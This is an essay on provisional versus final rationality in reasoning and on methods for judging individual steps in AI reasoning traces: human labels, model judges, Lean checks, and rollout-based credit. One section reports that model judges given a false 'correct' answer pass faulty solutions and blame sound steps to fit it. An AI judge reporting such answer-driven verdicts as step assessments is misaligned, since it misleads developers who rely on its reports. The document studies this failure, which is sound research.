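Staffel (2021), in *Pro tem rationality*, introduced a separate notion of rationality for transitional attitudes. "Pro tem" means "for the time being". She calls the kind that applies to conclusions pro toto rationality. A person's transitional attitude towards an answer to a question is pro tem rational at a given time if and only if it meets three conditions:

1. The person is using a permissible cognitive process to settle the question.
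2. The attitude is suitably attuned to the evidence she has considered up to that time, and to the manner in which she has considered it.
3. She properly bases the attitude on that evidence and on that manner of considering it.

In *Suspension in Inquiry* (2024), Staffel uses only the first two conditions to define which attitude would be rational for a person to adopt at that stage. The third condition adds that the person actually holds that attitude on the right basis.

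Fletcher's 90% confidence meets all three conditions. She formed it as part of a long and thorough deliberation, which is a permissible way to find a murderer, unlike consulting only astrological data. She had seen all the evidence but had only a superficial grasp of how it fitted together. Viewed that way, it pointed to Fred, so her confidence matched what she had understood. She also held it because of that reasoning.

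The counterinductive 2% fails the first condition because inferring the opposite of what the evidence seems to show is an impermissible process. It fails the second because Fletcher's understanding at that stage favoured Fred's guilt. Staffel doesn't discuss the third condition for this version. Fletcher did arrive at 2% by responding to the evidence, though perversely, so the two are causally linked, but this hardly seems like proper basing.

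Michele Palmira's *Provisional attitudes* illustrates pro tem rationality with a case where the answer never changes. Sarah adds up a large restaurant bill in her head and gets €357.77. It is rational for her to be 35% confident in this figure. She adds it up again on paper, course by course, and gets the same result, so 60% confidence becomes rational. A calculator then confirms it, and 80% becomes rational. A judge who looked only at the figure would see the same correct answer three times and could not tell that 80% confidence would have been too high after the mental arithmetic.

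Staffel deliberately doesn't specify what makes a process permissible, when an attitude is "suitably attuned", what counts as a manner of considering evidence, or what proper basing is. She wants the definition to be usable by people with different theories of justification, whether or not they allow rough shortcuts in reasoning. *Unfinished Business* (Staffel 2025) has a chapter on each of the first two conditions.

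The verdicts depend on how we define these notions, including "process". Staffel approves of the 90% partly because it belongs to a careful investigation. But the counterinductive Fletcher might go on to investigate just as carefully, and then her 2% would also belong to a careful investigation. A judge can fail her on the first condition only by treating the single inference as a separate process, which raises the problem of step boundaries again. The second condition is a safer basis for the verdict, since the 2% doesn't fit what Fletcher had understood, however we divide up her reasoning.

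"Suitably attuned" has a similar difficulty. Staffel allows a transitional attitude to be rational even when it rests on a superficial or flawed reading of the evidence, provided that the larger process gives the person a chance to correct her mistakes. But Staffel doesn't specify how flawed the reading may be. Suppose the first page of Fletcher's file records that Fred was in hospital on the night of the murder, and she skims past it. Her 90% confidence fits what she took in. The definition leaves open whether that confidence is rational, so that her only fault was in how she read the file, or whether being attuned to the evidence requires more than fitting the part she took in.

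Still, none of the three conditions involves the final answer, so a judge who knows what evidence someone has considered, and how, could apply them before the investigation ends.

### When a finished conclusion becomes provisional again

Someone who has reached a conclusion may also need to deliberate again. For example, Claire and Mallory have lunch and agree to split the bill equally with a 20% tip. Claire works out that they owe $25 each, and Mallory gets $27. Claire is right, but they are equally good at arithmetic and neither knows who made the mistake. Mallory's answer gives Claire what philosophers call higher-order evidence, evidence about the quality of her reasoning. Here it is misleading because her reasoning was fine.

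Philosophers have given three main answers to what Claire should do, and Staffel finds a problem with each. If Claire sticks to $25, she ignores a good reason to suspect a mistake. If she lowers her confidence, she departs from what the bill and the tip rate entail. The third answer is that she should keep believing $25 is correct while also believing that this belief is unjustified. This is epistemic akrasia, which means holding an attitude you judge to be unjustified.

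Staffel answers that once Claire learns of Mallory's result, she can no longer justifiably treat the question as settled, so her attitude becomes transitional again. Until she redoes the sum, she can rationally be about equally confident in $25 and $27, with perhaps a little confidence left for the possibility that both are wrong. Fifty per cent confidence makes sense while she checks, but not as a conclusion, because she knows that the sum has a correct answer and that she can find it.

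How far back a person has to go in her reasoning depends on which parts have become doubtful. Staffel borrows the example of Sam, a sleep-deprived detective who has correctly concluded that Lucy stole some jewels. A colleague reminds him how often he makes mistakes when he is tired. If he was alert while he narrowed the suspects down to two, but no better than guessing after that, he should keep the earlier eliminations and give each remaining suspect a 50% probability. He should also sleep before trying again, because rechecking while tired would be pointless. Claire needn't recheck her reasoning if the restaurant decides not to charge her group.

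Claire's original steps are still true and valid after what she learns from Mallory, but she is no longer justified in treating their result as final. She is right to lower her confidence in the correct answer from near certainty to 50%, even though this raises the squared error from about 0 to 0.25. It can be reasonable to withdraw a wrong figure, as in Trace D of the tank problem, or to provisionally withdraw a correct one, as Claire does.

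### Would one standard be enough?

Staffel accepts that using two standards of rationality departs considerably from ordinary epistemology. A simpler theory would use a single standard that takes account of how far someone's reasoning has got. Under that theory, Fletcher's 90% would be rational given her early grasp of the evidence, and her 2% given her later grasp.

Staffel objects that this doesn't explain why Fletcher treats the two attitudes differently. If both are degrees of confidence and both pass the same test, she should be as willing to announce at the start that Fred is guilty as she is to announce at the end that he's innocent. A defender of the single standard could reply that Fletcher holds back at first because she doubts that 90% is the right response to her evidence. Staffel answers that if Fletcher should be very confident that it is right, she has no reason to keep thinking,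 and if she should think it probably isn't, the theory makes her akratic, because she would hold a level of confidence she thinks is probably wrong. With two standards, Fletcher can regard 90% as her best view so far while expecting to abandon it.

In a footnote, Staffel admits that Fletcher might merely be unsure about her 90%, which isn't akrasia on a strict definition. Claire is a harder case for the single standard. She knows her evidence supports either certainty that the answer is $25 or certainty that it isn't, so she knows it doesn't support 50%. Staffel adds that a single standard can't explain why Claire's 50% is better than being twice as confident in Mallory's answer as in her own, since Claire is sure the evidence supports neither.

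That last argument is weak, because Claire can compare two wrong attitudes by how far wrong each is likely to be. Suppose when she and Mallory disagree, each is right half the time. If Claire always gives her own answer 50%, her squared error is 0.25 every time. If she always gives it one third, her average squared error is ½ × (⅔)² + ½ × (⅓)², or about 0.28. So a single standard that measures expected error favours 50%.

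The argument from action isn't conclusive either. People sometimes have good reason not to act on a terminal attitude. A detective who has finished reasoning about her present evidence may still hold off on an arrest if a decisive test result is due in the morning. A defender of the single standard can say that Fletcher's 90% was perfectly rational but that she stood to gain by thinking longer before acting on it. Staffel herself gives part of this explanation when she cites I. J. Good's theorem, which shows that decisions have higher expected value when they use all the available evidence, if using it takes no time or other resources.

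The charge of akrasia remains. Staffel seems right that Claire isn't irrational in the same way as someone who believes something while thinking she shouldn't. A defender could say that Claire's 50% is the best she can do for now, even though it falls short of what her evidence supports. But this reply already uses one standard for attitudes held during reasoning and another for conclusions, which is more or less what Staffel proposes.

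### Neutral attitudes and the gardener

According to Staffel, Matthew McGrath's theory of people who haven't made up their minds distinguishes suspending judgement from being agnostic. Suspending judgement means putting off a judgement, which practical considerations can justify, such as the prospect of better evidence tomorrow. Being agnostic means having a middling degree of confidence, which only considerations such as one's present evidence can justify.

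McGrath's theory works well for a detective, Fletcher, who is agnostic because her evidence is inconclusive and suspends judgement because she expects DNA results in the morning. Staffel changes the case so that the evidence already points to the gardener. Fletcher could work this out in another couple of hours, but she goes home to rest, which she is entitled to do. McGrath's theory can't explain why it is fine for her to be agnostic, because her evidence supports high confidence in the gardener's guilt. The DNA results don't explain it either, because Staffel thinks Fletcher could be justifiably agnostic while still deliberating even if no further evidence were coming.

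On Staffel's theory, Fletcher's agnosticism only has to fit the stage of reasoning she has reached, because she is still deliberating. One could instead say that it is justified because she doesn't yet appreciate what her evidence shows. Staffel replies with the case of Detective Tupper, who jumps to a conclusion from some of his evidence and fails to see that the rest undermines it. That failure shouldn't count in his favour. Since he has reached a conclusion, Staffel's theory requires his attitude to fit all his evidence.

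But suppose Tupper is just as confident, for the same bad reasons, and adds that he is still thinking. His attitude is now transitional, and it fits his poor grasp of the evidence. If it is still irrational, that must be because his way of thinking is impermissible or because being "suitably attuned" requires more than such a fit. The difference between Tupper and Fletcher then depends on how well each of them reasons, and the distinction between terminal and transitional attitudes doesn't explain it.

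### Does reasoning produce new evidence?

On a more radical alternative, Fletcher's evidence changes while she thinks. Each connection she notices is a new piece of evidence, so her evidence supports different attitudes at different times, and one standard is enough. Staffel replied in 2019 that this conflicts with how people describe their own reasoning. Fletcher would naturally say that she first thought the evidence incriminated Fred and then realized that it didn't. On this alternative, she would be mistaken, because the evidence she had at first did incriminate him.

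In 2024 Staffel added that the view leads to a regress. Suppose that Fletcher's evidence E supports a hypothesis h, and that she must see that E supports h to be justified in believing h. According to the view, seeing this gives her new evidence, so her total evidence grows to E\*. But justification depends on total evidence, so she must also see that E\* supports h. That insight enlarges her evidence again, and so on without end.

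Someone could stop the regress by denying that justification depends on total evidence, or by denying that it requires insight into what the evidence supports. Staffel argues that the view could then no longer explain why Fletcher's growing insight changes what she may believe. The remaining option is to deny that insights are evidence, which means giving up the view.

A more moderate version, which Staffel draws from Brian Weatherson, is that people need extra evidence only for inferences that aren't obvious. This would stop the regress, because once Fletcher has seen that E supports h, it is obvious that E\* does too. Staffel answers that the inference to the gardener might also be obvious, and that Fletcher may not have thought about the right two facts at the same time. That is a fair counterexample, although a defender could reply that bringing the two facts together is part of what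 reasoning adds to Fletcher's evidence. Staffel claims only that her theory is the only one left "at least for now".

This dispute affects how a judge should treat the earlier lines in a trace. If reasoning produces evidence, it is natural to treat each line as a further premise, so in trace B "a quarter is 80" would become part of the solver's case for 106.7. On Staffel's theory, the evidence is only the wording of the problem and whatever arithmetic the solver knows. The earlier lines show what she has concluded from that evidence, and a false line is never a reason in favour of an answer.

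### Palmira's hypotheses

Palmira proposes his own provisional attitude, which he calls hypothesis. Someone who hypothesizes that p leans towards p as the answer and directs her inquiry towards establishing it, but is only prepared to conjecture it. Her hypothesis is rational, even if her evidence does not support it, as long as it comes from the best method realistically available to her for making progress on the question, given her limited memory, attention and computing power.

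Staffel considers the two theories compatible. A hypothesis favours one answer and tends to stay fixed for a while, whereas transitional attitudes cover all the possible answers and shift as the person thinks. She also objects that Palmira doesn't specify how confident anyone should be, for example after discovering a disagreement like Claire's. That is true, but his theory, unlike hers, covers guesses that are worth making because they lead to checking. "Roughly half should be left, so try 120 and check it" is a sensible opening to the tank problem even if the solver has very little confidence in 120.

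A judge therefore has to know which kind of attitude a step expresses. Suppose Fletcher writes "Fred is innocent" in her notebook after her first look at the evidence. If the note reports her confidence, she has made the counterinductive mistake. But she might be 90% sure that he's guilty and be writing down an assumption to work from, because she has found that the quickest way to test a neat case is to assume someone planted the evidence and look for signs of it. The same note could then be a good step by Palmira's standard.

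## Labelling steps by inspection

Someone labelling the steps of a trace has only the text and can't ask Fletcher what she meant by "Fred is innocent". The labeller divides the text into steps, reads everything up to the step in question and judges that step. If it is wrong, the labeller also has to decide whether to continue to the next.

### Cutting, reading and deciding

In *ProcessBench*, a widely used test of step judges, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that splitting solutions at blank lines cut some into fragments and left others in long paragraphs with several inferences each. They removed every line break and had a language model insert new ones between complete steps. The model also altered the wording in under 0.5% of solutions. In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) avoid that risk with a fixed rule that cuts at a blank line only if it follows the end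 of a sentence. This makes cuts in the middle of algebra or computer code less likely.

The format of a trace also affects how well a judge does. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports that language models find their own first mistake more accurately in structured traces than in unstructured ones, and that the difference grows with model size.

Even a judge who reads the steps in order can blame the wrong one. Suppose a solver of the tank problem writes, "A quarter and a third make seven twelfths. So 140 litres go. That leaves 100." The first sentence is correct arithmetic, and a hurried judge may notice nothing wrong until the 100. But the mistake was adding the fractions, because the third applies only to what remains. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) describes this as a gap between where an error shows and where it began.

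The judge also needs a rule about what counts as an error. Zheng and colleagues count missing conditions and justifications as errors if they affect whether the solution is valid. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) looks for the earliest step that commits to a false claim, and doesn't count a plausible claim as false just because its proof is missing. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) grades competition proofs more strictly, giving no credit for "X follows from Y" unless the solver has justified Y and applied it properly. A true statement given without proof can therefore be accepted under one rule and marked as an error under another.

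### Lightman and colleagues' 800,000 labels

The best-known labelling project is still the one Lightman and colleagues ran at OpenAI. A version of GPT-4 wrote solutions to problems from MATH, a collection of competition questions. To join the main phase, labellers had to mark 30 test questions and agree with the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time.

Labellers marked each step positive, negative or neutral. The paper's main text describes neutral as a label for ambiguous steps, but the appendix more specifically defines a neutral step as one that is appropriate, reasonable, correct and easy to verify. A positive step also had to make progress towards the solution. Under that rule, "240 litres is 24,000 centilitres" would be neutral. Early in the project, labellers judged several alternative next steps at a time. The solution then continued from a random positive step, or from a neutral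 one if none was positive. Solutions built this way often got stuck in long runs of neutral steps.

The team collected 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions. After removing quality-control items and steps that labellers couldn't finish, they had about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. They released the whole collection as PRM800K.

The final answer influenced which solutions people labelled. The team mostly chose solutions that reached a wrong answer but that their current process reward model rated highly, because the model must have rated at least one step in each incorrectly. Only 14.2% of the labelled solutions reached the correct answer, although 73.1% of the labelled steps were correct.

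In the main phase, labellers stopped at the first negative step. Lightman and colleagues gave two reasons. First, stopping there kept the comparison with outcome supervision simple. If a solution is correct, both methods indicate that all its steps are correct. If it is wrong, an outcome label shows that there is a mistake somewhere, and a process label also shows where the first one is. Labelling later steps would have given process supervision a further advantage. Second, it kept the amount of human labelling work similar for the two methods, because without an answer key, a person has to find the first mistake to know that a solution is wrong.

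The team then trained a process reward model to predict the labels. It estimated the probability that each step was correct and multiplied these estimates to score the solution, so a two-step solution with estimates of 0.9 and 0.8 would score 0.72. For each of 500 test problems, GPT-4 wrote 1,860 solutions and the reward model picked the one with the highest score. That solution had the right final answer for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% when a reward model trained on outcomes was used and 69.6% when the most common answer was taken.

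These figures are hard to interpret because the two reward models were trained on different data. The outcome model's training set was about ten times larger, but it had not been selected for wrong solutions that looked convincing. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment that trained both kinds of model on the same solutions, using the large process reward model instead of humans to label them. Process supervision again did better. It also did better on 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, by 72.9% to 63.8%. OpenAI said at the time that it was unknown how far the results would extend beyond mathematics.

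All these percentages are rates of correct final answers. They show that step labels are good for training a model to choose between solutions, but not how often the model judges individual steps correctly.

Since then, developers have automated much of the labelling. Many derive labels from rollouts, and others use a language model to find the mistake. Gadetsky and colleagues trained a process reward model on the solutions in PRM800K without using any of the labels. But careful annotation still helps. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), the model with the best overall result on ProcessBench had additional large-scale step supervision, while a model trained on automatically generated "pseudo-labels" did very badly.

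### After the first error

The usual reason for stopping at the first mistake has also changed. It is now that the correctness of later steps can be "ambiguous or debatable", as Zheng and colleagues put it. If a solver gets *x* = 2 when *x* is 3, the algebra that follows may be valid but use the wrong number. Gadetsky and colleagues also call such steps ambiguous, and *The Weakest Link Tells It All* labels prefixes for much the same reason. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) discards everything after the first error to avoid judging those steps.

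*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) explains why the steps after a wrong step are hard to label. The solver can follow a correct process and get wrong numbers, as in the second step of trace B, or follow a wrong process and get correct numbers, as in the second step of trace C.

But these examples show only that "correct" has more than one meaning. B's second step is a valid inference with a false conclusion, so its label is clear once a judge has chosen a standard.

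Prefix labels, which mark whether the trace so far contains an error, lose this information. B and C are both labelled "error" after each of the first two steps, although B's second step is a sound inference and C's is a new mistake. If a solver makes one slip in the third line of a proof and then reasons perfectly for twenty lines, every prefix from the third line onwards is labelled "error", just as it would be if all twenty lines were nonsense.

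Prefix labels are good enough for a developer who wants to discard faulty traces or have the model start again from the last sound step, since both require only the location of the first error. They are less suitable for traces that recover from a mistake. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* considers only reasoning without self-correction in its main text, but says that a simple conceptual change extends the method to traces that backtrack.

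People who label every step need a rule for steps that depend on an earlier error. Pandit and colleagues mark all such steps wrong, following the strict grading of mathematics competitions. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about sound recordings, fails a later step if it uses the error as a "load-bearing premise", and labels it a propagated error of the same type as the original. A step that abandons or corrects the error passes. Mukherjee and colleagues distinguish native errors from accumulation errors, which preserves the most information about B.

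Here is how these rules would treat the second step of each faulty tank trace, with D cut at "no":

| Rule | B2: sound division of a wrong figure | C2: wrong division, right total | D2: correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at the first error (Lightman and colleagues, Zheng and colleagues) | No label | No label | No label |
| Label prefixes (*The Weakest Link Tells It All*) | Error | Error | Error |
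| Fail every dependent step (Pandit and colleagues) | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| Trace the error to its source (*AudioProcessBench*) | Wrong, propagated | Wrong, new mistake | Right |
| Separate native from accumulation errors (Mukherjee and colleagues) | Accumulation error | Native error | Right |

### Human annotators

A human expert can apply any of the four standards, for example by calling a valid step pointless or noticing that a proof has left out a case. In one solution that Pandit and colleagues studied, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proved an equation for a single input and then treated it as true in general. The human annotators objected that it held "only at one point", but a fairly strong model judge accepted the step.

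This kind of inspection is slow. Pandit and colleagues' annotators and reviewers spent over 500 hours on 1,860 steps, or more than 16 minutes per step.

Experts also disagree, particularly about where an error is. Zheng and colleagues had three annotators with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics label each solution, and added up to two more if the first three disagreed. They discarded about 30% of the solutions because no three annotators agreed. For the hardest problems, the first three annotators agreed on fewer than half of the faulty solutions kept in the test.

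Yeadon and colleagues found the same thing in physics. In a pilot study, pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a trace contained an error, but only 43% of the time on the exact step where it began. The main study compared physicists' labels with those from a debate between two language models. Where both identified a faulty step, they picked the same one 51.4% of the time, against about 15% by chance. Labels differ partly because two neighbouring steps can both be defensible choices for the first error.

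It's also hard to keep the final answer out of the labelling. Zheng and colleagues' annotators didn't have to solve the problems, but they hesitated when they were unsure of the right approach, so the researchers gave them reference solutions. The researchers also discarded the few cases in which the annotators found no error but the final answer was wrong. This probably removed some bad labels, but it also made the choice of which labels to keep depend partly on the final answer.

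### Model judges

Using a language model to read a trace is far cheaper than using an expert. The simplest method is to give a general-purpose model the problem and the numbered steps and ask it to find the first error. The model can reason at length before answering, whereas a typical process reward model scores each step immediately. That may be why, in Zheng and colleagues' tests, general-purpose models did better than most of the process reward models available in 2024.

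Gadetsky and colleagues don't ask for a written verdict. They insert a plus or minus sign after each step and measure how probable the model finds each sign. If *p*ₜ⁺ and *p*ₜ⁻ are the probabilities of a plus and a minus after step *t*, the score for a first error at step *j* is

log *p*ⱼ⁻ + the sum of log *p*ₜ⁺ over all steps *t* before *j*

For a trace with no error, the score is the sum of log *p*ₜ⁺ over all its steps. If the model gives a minus after the first step of trace B a probability of 0.7, and a minus after the second step a probability of 0.2 when the first has a plus, then the scores without the logarithms are 0.7 for an error at the first step, 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 for an error at the second, and 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 for no error. An error at the first step is therefore the most likely result. The score for an error at a given step does not depend on any later steps, so the method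 always uses first-error labelling.

A model can score several traces together, because models tend to judge better when they can compare examples. A process reward model trained to match these joint scores was up to 15 percentage points more accurate at finding the first error in a trace than the original model judging each trace alone.

A model judge can identify the faulty step for the wrong reason. *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a judge that correctly identified the second step of a handshake problem as wrong, but then changed the answer to 22 instead of 12. The paper therefore credits a judge with finding an error only if its correction leads to a valid solution.

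Another weakness is that model judges rely heavily on the correct final answer when they have it. Yeadon and colleagues collected 237 solutions to 79 difficult physics questions and had eight models look for errors, with and without the correct answer. Knowing the answer raised the share of wrong-answer solutions they flagged by 30 percentage points, but there was no evidence that it helped them find errors in solutions that reached the right answer.

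They then gave seven of the judges solutions with wrong answers and presented those answers as known to be correct. The judges flagged these solutions 66 percentage points less often than when they had the true answer, and 39 points less often than when they had no reference answer. In 177 cases, a judge had pinpointed the first error without a reference answer. When given the false answer, it passed the solution in 55% of those cases.

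Conversely, flagging rose by 58 points when a sound solution appeared alongside a wrong answer labelled as correct. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the judge blamed a correct step in the middle of the solution, although it could have reported that the answers didn't match.

Yeadon and colleagues point out that relying on an answer certified as correct isn't necessarily irrational. A wrong answer is good evidence of a mistake somewhere in the solution. But a judge who relies on that evidence isn't judging the step independently, even if they name a particular step and give a reason. The stronger judges were no less vulnerable to a false answer. Anthropic's Fable 5 flagged 83% of the wrong-answer solutions when given no answer, but 19% when given the false one.

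Developers' instructions can strengthen or weaken this dependence. The labelling prompt in *Cliff* (2026) tells the judge that a solution whose answer matches the reference is "almost always correct", and to fail it only for an undeniable error. *AudioProcessBench* requires labels that the judge could derive from the recording, the question and the steps alone, and forbids justifying them by working backwards from the known answer. Leaving the answer out of the prompt is safest.

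### Formal proof checkers

A proof checker such as Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics, is the clearest example of judging a step without the final answer. The user states a claim in Lean's formal language and supplies a proof, and a small program checks every inference against fixed rules. The program will accept a proof that a quarter of 240 is 60 without any information about how much water is left at the end. It will reject any proof that a quarter of 240 is 80, and the user can prove that this claim is false.

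A user could also separate validity from truth in Lean by proving that *if* 160 litres remain, then drawing off a third leaves 106⅔. That conditional is the correct part of B's second step, and proving it doesn't require that 160 litres actually remained.

A rejected proof is less informative than an accepted one. Lean may reject it because the claim is false, or only because the proof skips a detail that a human reader would supply. Lean also does not assess whether a step is sensible or useful, so it would accept both the conversion to centilitres and the first subtraction.

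The main limitation is that most traces are in ordinary language, so a person or a model has to translate them first. Lean can check that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement matches the original problem. Suppose someone translates the tank problem as 240 − 240/4 − 240/3, which subtracts a third of the full tank instead of a third of what remains. Lean would still accept a valid proof that the result is 100, because the error is in the translation and not in the proof.

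Smaller mismatches can also cause errors. If a user declares the quantities as natural numbers, Lean's division drops any remainder, so 160 divided by 3 is 53. Someone has to notice that the problem is about litres, which can be fractional.

In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, which it announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many, but not all, came with Lean proofs. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) that, according to OpenAI, the results without formal proofs could contain errors. A mathematician who wants to rely on one of those results has to inspect the argument line by line. If there is a Lean proof, she can concentrate on whether the formal theorem and its definitions match the manuscript's claim. Even then, only the theorem is certain, because the formal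 proof may take a different route from the written one, and a step in the manuscript could still be wrong.

### Testing the judges

ProcessBench contains 3,400 solutions to problems ranging from grade-school arithmetic to mathematical olympiads. For each solution, a judge must name the earliest faulty step or say that no step is faulty. Naming the second step of trace B would count as a failure, even though that step's conclusion is false.

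The score combines two accuracies. One is the share of faulty solutions for which the judge names the right step, and the other is the share of sound solutions that it passes. The F1 score is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × (accuracy on faulty) × (accuracy on sound) / (accuracy on faulty + accuracy on sound)

With 100 faulty solutions and 100 sound ones, a judge who names the right step in 60 of the faulty solutions and passes 90 of the sound ones has an F1 score of 2 × 0.6 × 0.9 / (0.6 + 0.9), or 0.72. A judge who passes everything has accuracies of 0 and 1, which give an ordinary average of 0.5 but an F1 score of 0.

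In 2024, OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9 out of 100 and its GPT-4o scored 61.9. A process reward model that Zheng and colleagues trained on PRM800K scored 56.5, while one trained on labels from rollouts scored 31.5.

Pandit and colleagues built Hard2Verify because such tests had become too easy to show how well judges would assess the best models' work. It has 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to recent olympiad-level problems. Most of the problems are open-ended, so a judge often has no short answer to remember or compare. One large process reward model scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but 37.3 on the same task in Hard2Verify. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B fell from 58.0 to 2.5. The weaker judges failed mainly because they marked almost every step correct.

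GPT-5 scored highest at finding the first error, with 69.7. When Pandit and colleagues asked it to judge every step and took the first one it marked wrong as its answer, its score rose to 75.7. That instruction helped many of the stronger judges but made several weaker ones worse.

GPT-5 scored 85.8 when it judged each step separately and didn't have to find the first error. Wang and colleagues repeated that test with the same prompt on the newer GPT-5.4, which scored 85.3, no improvement. With their own prompt, GPT-5.4 scored 83.9, ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 at 73.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 69.5. The steps Opus marked as faulty usually were, but it missed more than a third of the faulty steps.

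Combining several judges can help, depending on how it's done. Pandit and colleagues had a small model judge the same solutions up to 16 times with little time to think. A majority vote was hardly better than a single reading, while letting the model think longer worked much better. Wang and colleagues ran three copies of a larger open model at high effort and had a moderator combine their findings or lead a debate between them. This setup beat Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro by up to 12 points, at 8% to 16% of the cost of using Opus.

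There is less evidence about the newest models. *Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to find errors without showing it the reference answers. A second OpenAI model checked 48 of the places GPT-6 Astra had marked and judged that 42 contained real errors. That is encouraging, but GPT-6 Astra received only traces that had reached a wrong answer, so the result doesn't show how often it would mark errors in sound traces. Two models from the same company may also make the same mistakes, and the check couldn't reveal errors that GPT-6 Astra had missed.

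Yeadon and colleagues' physics solutions are a broader test, because they include sound solutions as well as faulty ones and the judges can work without the answer. Fable 5 did best at telling the two apart, with an average accuracy of 84% across the two groups, where guessing would give 50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 80%, and three of the eight judges were at 54% or below. The judges were much worse at finding the exact faulty step, naming the right one in an average of 26% of the faulty solutions. Doubtful labels may explain some of those failures, but the average was still only 38% on the 19 solutions where the physicists, the debating models and the final adjudicator had all chosen the same step.

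## Assigning fault to steps from the final answer

Pandit and colleagues' experts spent more than 16 minutes on each step, while a program can check a final answer against a key almost instantly. Many developers therefore use the verdict on the answer to infer which steps deserve credit or blame, without inspecting the steps themselves. Engineers call this the credit assignment problem, and it is hard because a trace with hundreds of steps gets only one verdict.

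### The same credit for every step

The crudest solution is to give each step the verdict on the whole trace. In one widely used kind of outcome-supervised training, the developer samples a group of traces for the same problem and compares each trace's reward with the group's average. Every step of a trace with reward *r* then receives the same credit:

credit = (*r* − group mean) / group standard deviation

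If the group consists of traces A to D of the tank problem, the rewards are 1, 0, 1 and 1. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so every step of A, C and D gets a credit of +0.577 and every step of B gets −1.732. Training makes steps with positive credit more likely and steps with negative credit less likely, so both of C's slips become more likely and B's correct division of 160 by 3 becomes less likely.

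Developers rely on averaging to correct this. A training run covers thousands of problems, and an arithmetic slip usually leads to a wrong answer, because two errors seldom cancel out as they do in C. Over the whole run, careful arithmetic therefore tends to get more credit than careless arithmetic.

Suppose a solver gets the first step of the tank problem right three times in four. It reaches the right answer 7/8 of the time after a correct first step, but only 3/8 of the time after starting with "a quarter is 80", so it is right 3/4 of the time overall. Before dividing by the standard deviation, the average credit is 3/8 − 3/4 = −0.375 for the slip and 7/8 − 3/4 = +0.125 for the correct step, so both now have the right sign.

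Averaging can't correct a fault that doesn't affect the answers. If a solver always backs up a correct formula with a false theorem, its answers are right and the false theorem gets positive credit every time, so more data only reinforces the habit. Averaging is also slow when traces are long. A single mistake in a 400-step trace gives the other 399 steps negative credit, and it takes many more traces to offset that credit.

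Some reward models spread credit evenly too. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* describes methods that add up or average a model's scores for the steps and train the model until the result matches the verdict on the answer. Every step in a trace then gets the same training signal, so the model has trouble learning to distinguish a wrong step from the correct steps before it.

### Rollouts

A finer method is to stop the trace after a given step and see which answers it could lead to. In *Math-Shepherd*, Peiyi Wang, Lei Li and colleagues (2023) defined the quality of a step as "its potential to deduce the correct answer" and estimated this without human labellers. A language model, called the completer, finishes the solution *N* times from that step, and a program compares each answer with the key. They took the idea from Monte Carlo tree search, which game-playing programs use to evaluate a position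 by playing on from it many times.

The results give two possible labels for the step:

- **Hard label:** 1 if at least one of the *N* completions reaches the right answer, and 0 if none does.
- **Soft label:** the number of completions that reach the right answer, divided by *N*.

Suppose a completer tries the tank problem eight times from each of three starting points. These counts are invented, but they match the figures above:

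- Before any step, 6 of 8 completions succeed.
- After "A quarter is 60, leaving 180", 7 of 8 succeed.
- After "A quarter is 80, leaving 160", 3 of 8 succeed, because the completer sometimes repairs the slip.

The soft labels are 0.875 for the sound step and 0.375 for the slip. Both steps have a hard label of 1, so the hard label doesn't distinguish them. The value before any step is 0.75, so the advantage is 0.875 − 0.75 = +0.125 for the sound step and 0.375 − 0.75 = −0.375 for the slip. The average credits from the first method would reach these values only after many traces.

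The second step of A, B and C states the answer, so the value after it is simply 1 or 0. Here are all the verdicts together:

| Step | Uniform credit | Hard label | Soft label | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1: sound | +0.577 | 1 | 0.875 | +0.125 |
| A2: sound | +0.577 | 1 | 1 | +0.125 |
| B1: slip | −1.732 | 1 | 0.375 | −0.375 |
| B2: valid division of a wrong figure | −1.732 | 0 | 0 | −0.375 |
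| C1: the same slip | +0.577 | 1 | 0.375 | −0.375 |
| C2: wrong division, right total | +0.577 | 1 | 1 | +0.625 |

The advantages in each trace add up to its reward minus 0.75, which is +0.25 for A and C and −0.75 for B. They divide the credit among the steps, whereas the first method gives each step the same amount. This is an improvement because the slip now has the same negative score in C as in B. But C's wrong division has the highest advantage in the table, and B's valid division scores as low as the slip. More completions wouldn't change this, because an advantage measures how useful a step is for reaching the right answer, and after "leaving 160" a lucky miscalculation is more useful than a correct calculation.

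### How many completions, and whose

Peiyi Wang and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter completer and eight completions per step to label about 170,000 solutions to grade-school problems and 270,000 to competition problems. To check the method, they labelled 160 grade-school steps by hand. The hard labels were 86% accurate with a 70-billion-parameter completer and four completions per step. Two older methods, which compared each step with reference solutions, were 61% to 76% accurate.

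Drawing more than four completions made the hard labels less accurate, because more wrong steps passed. In the tank problem, if each completion has a 3/8 chance of succeeding after the slip, the chance that at least one succeeds is 85% with four completions and 98% with eight. With enough completions, almost any step that leaves some chance of reaching the correct answer will pass.

Difficult problems produce the opposite mistake. If a sound step leaves the completer only a 5% chance of success, all eight completions will fail about two-thirds of the time, giving the step a hard label of 0.

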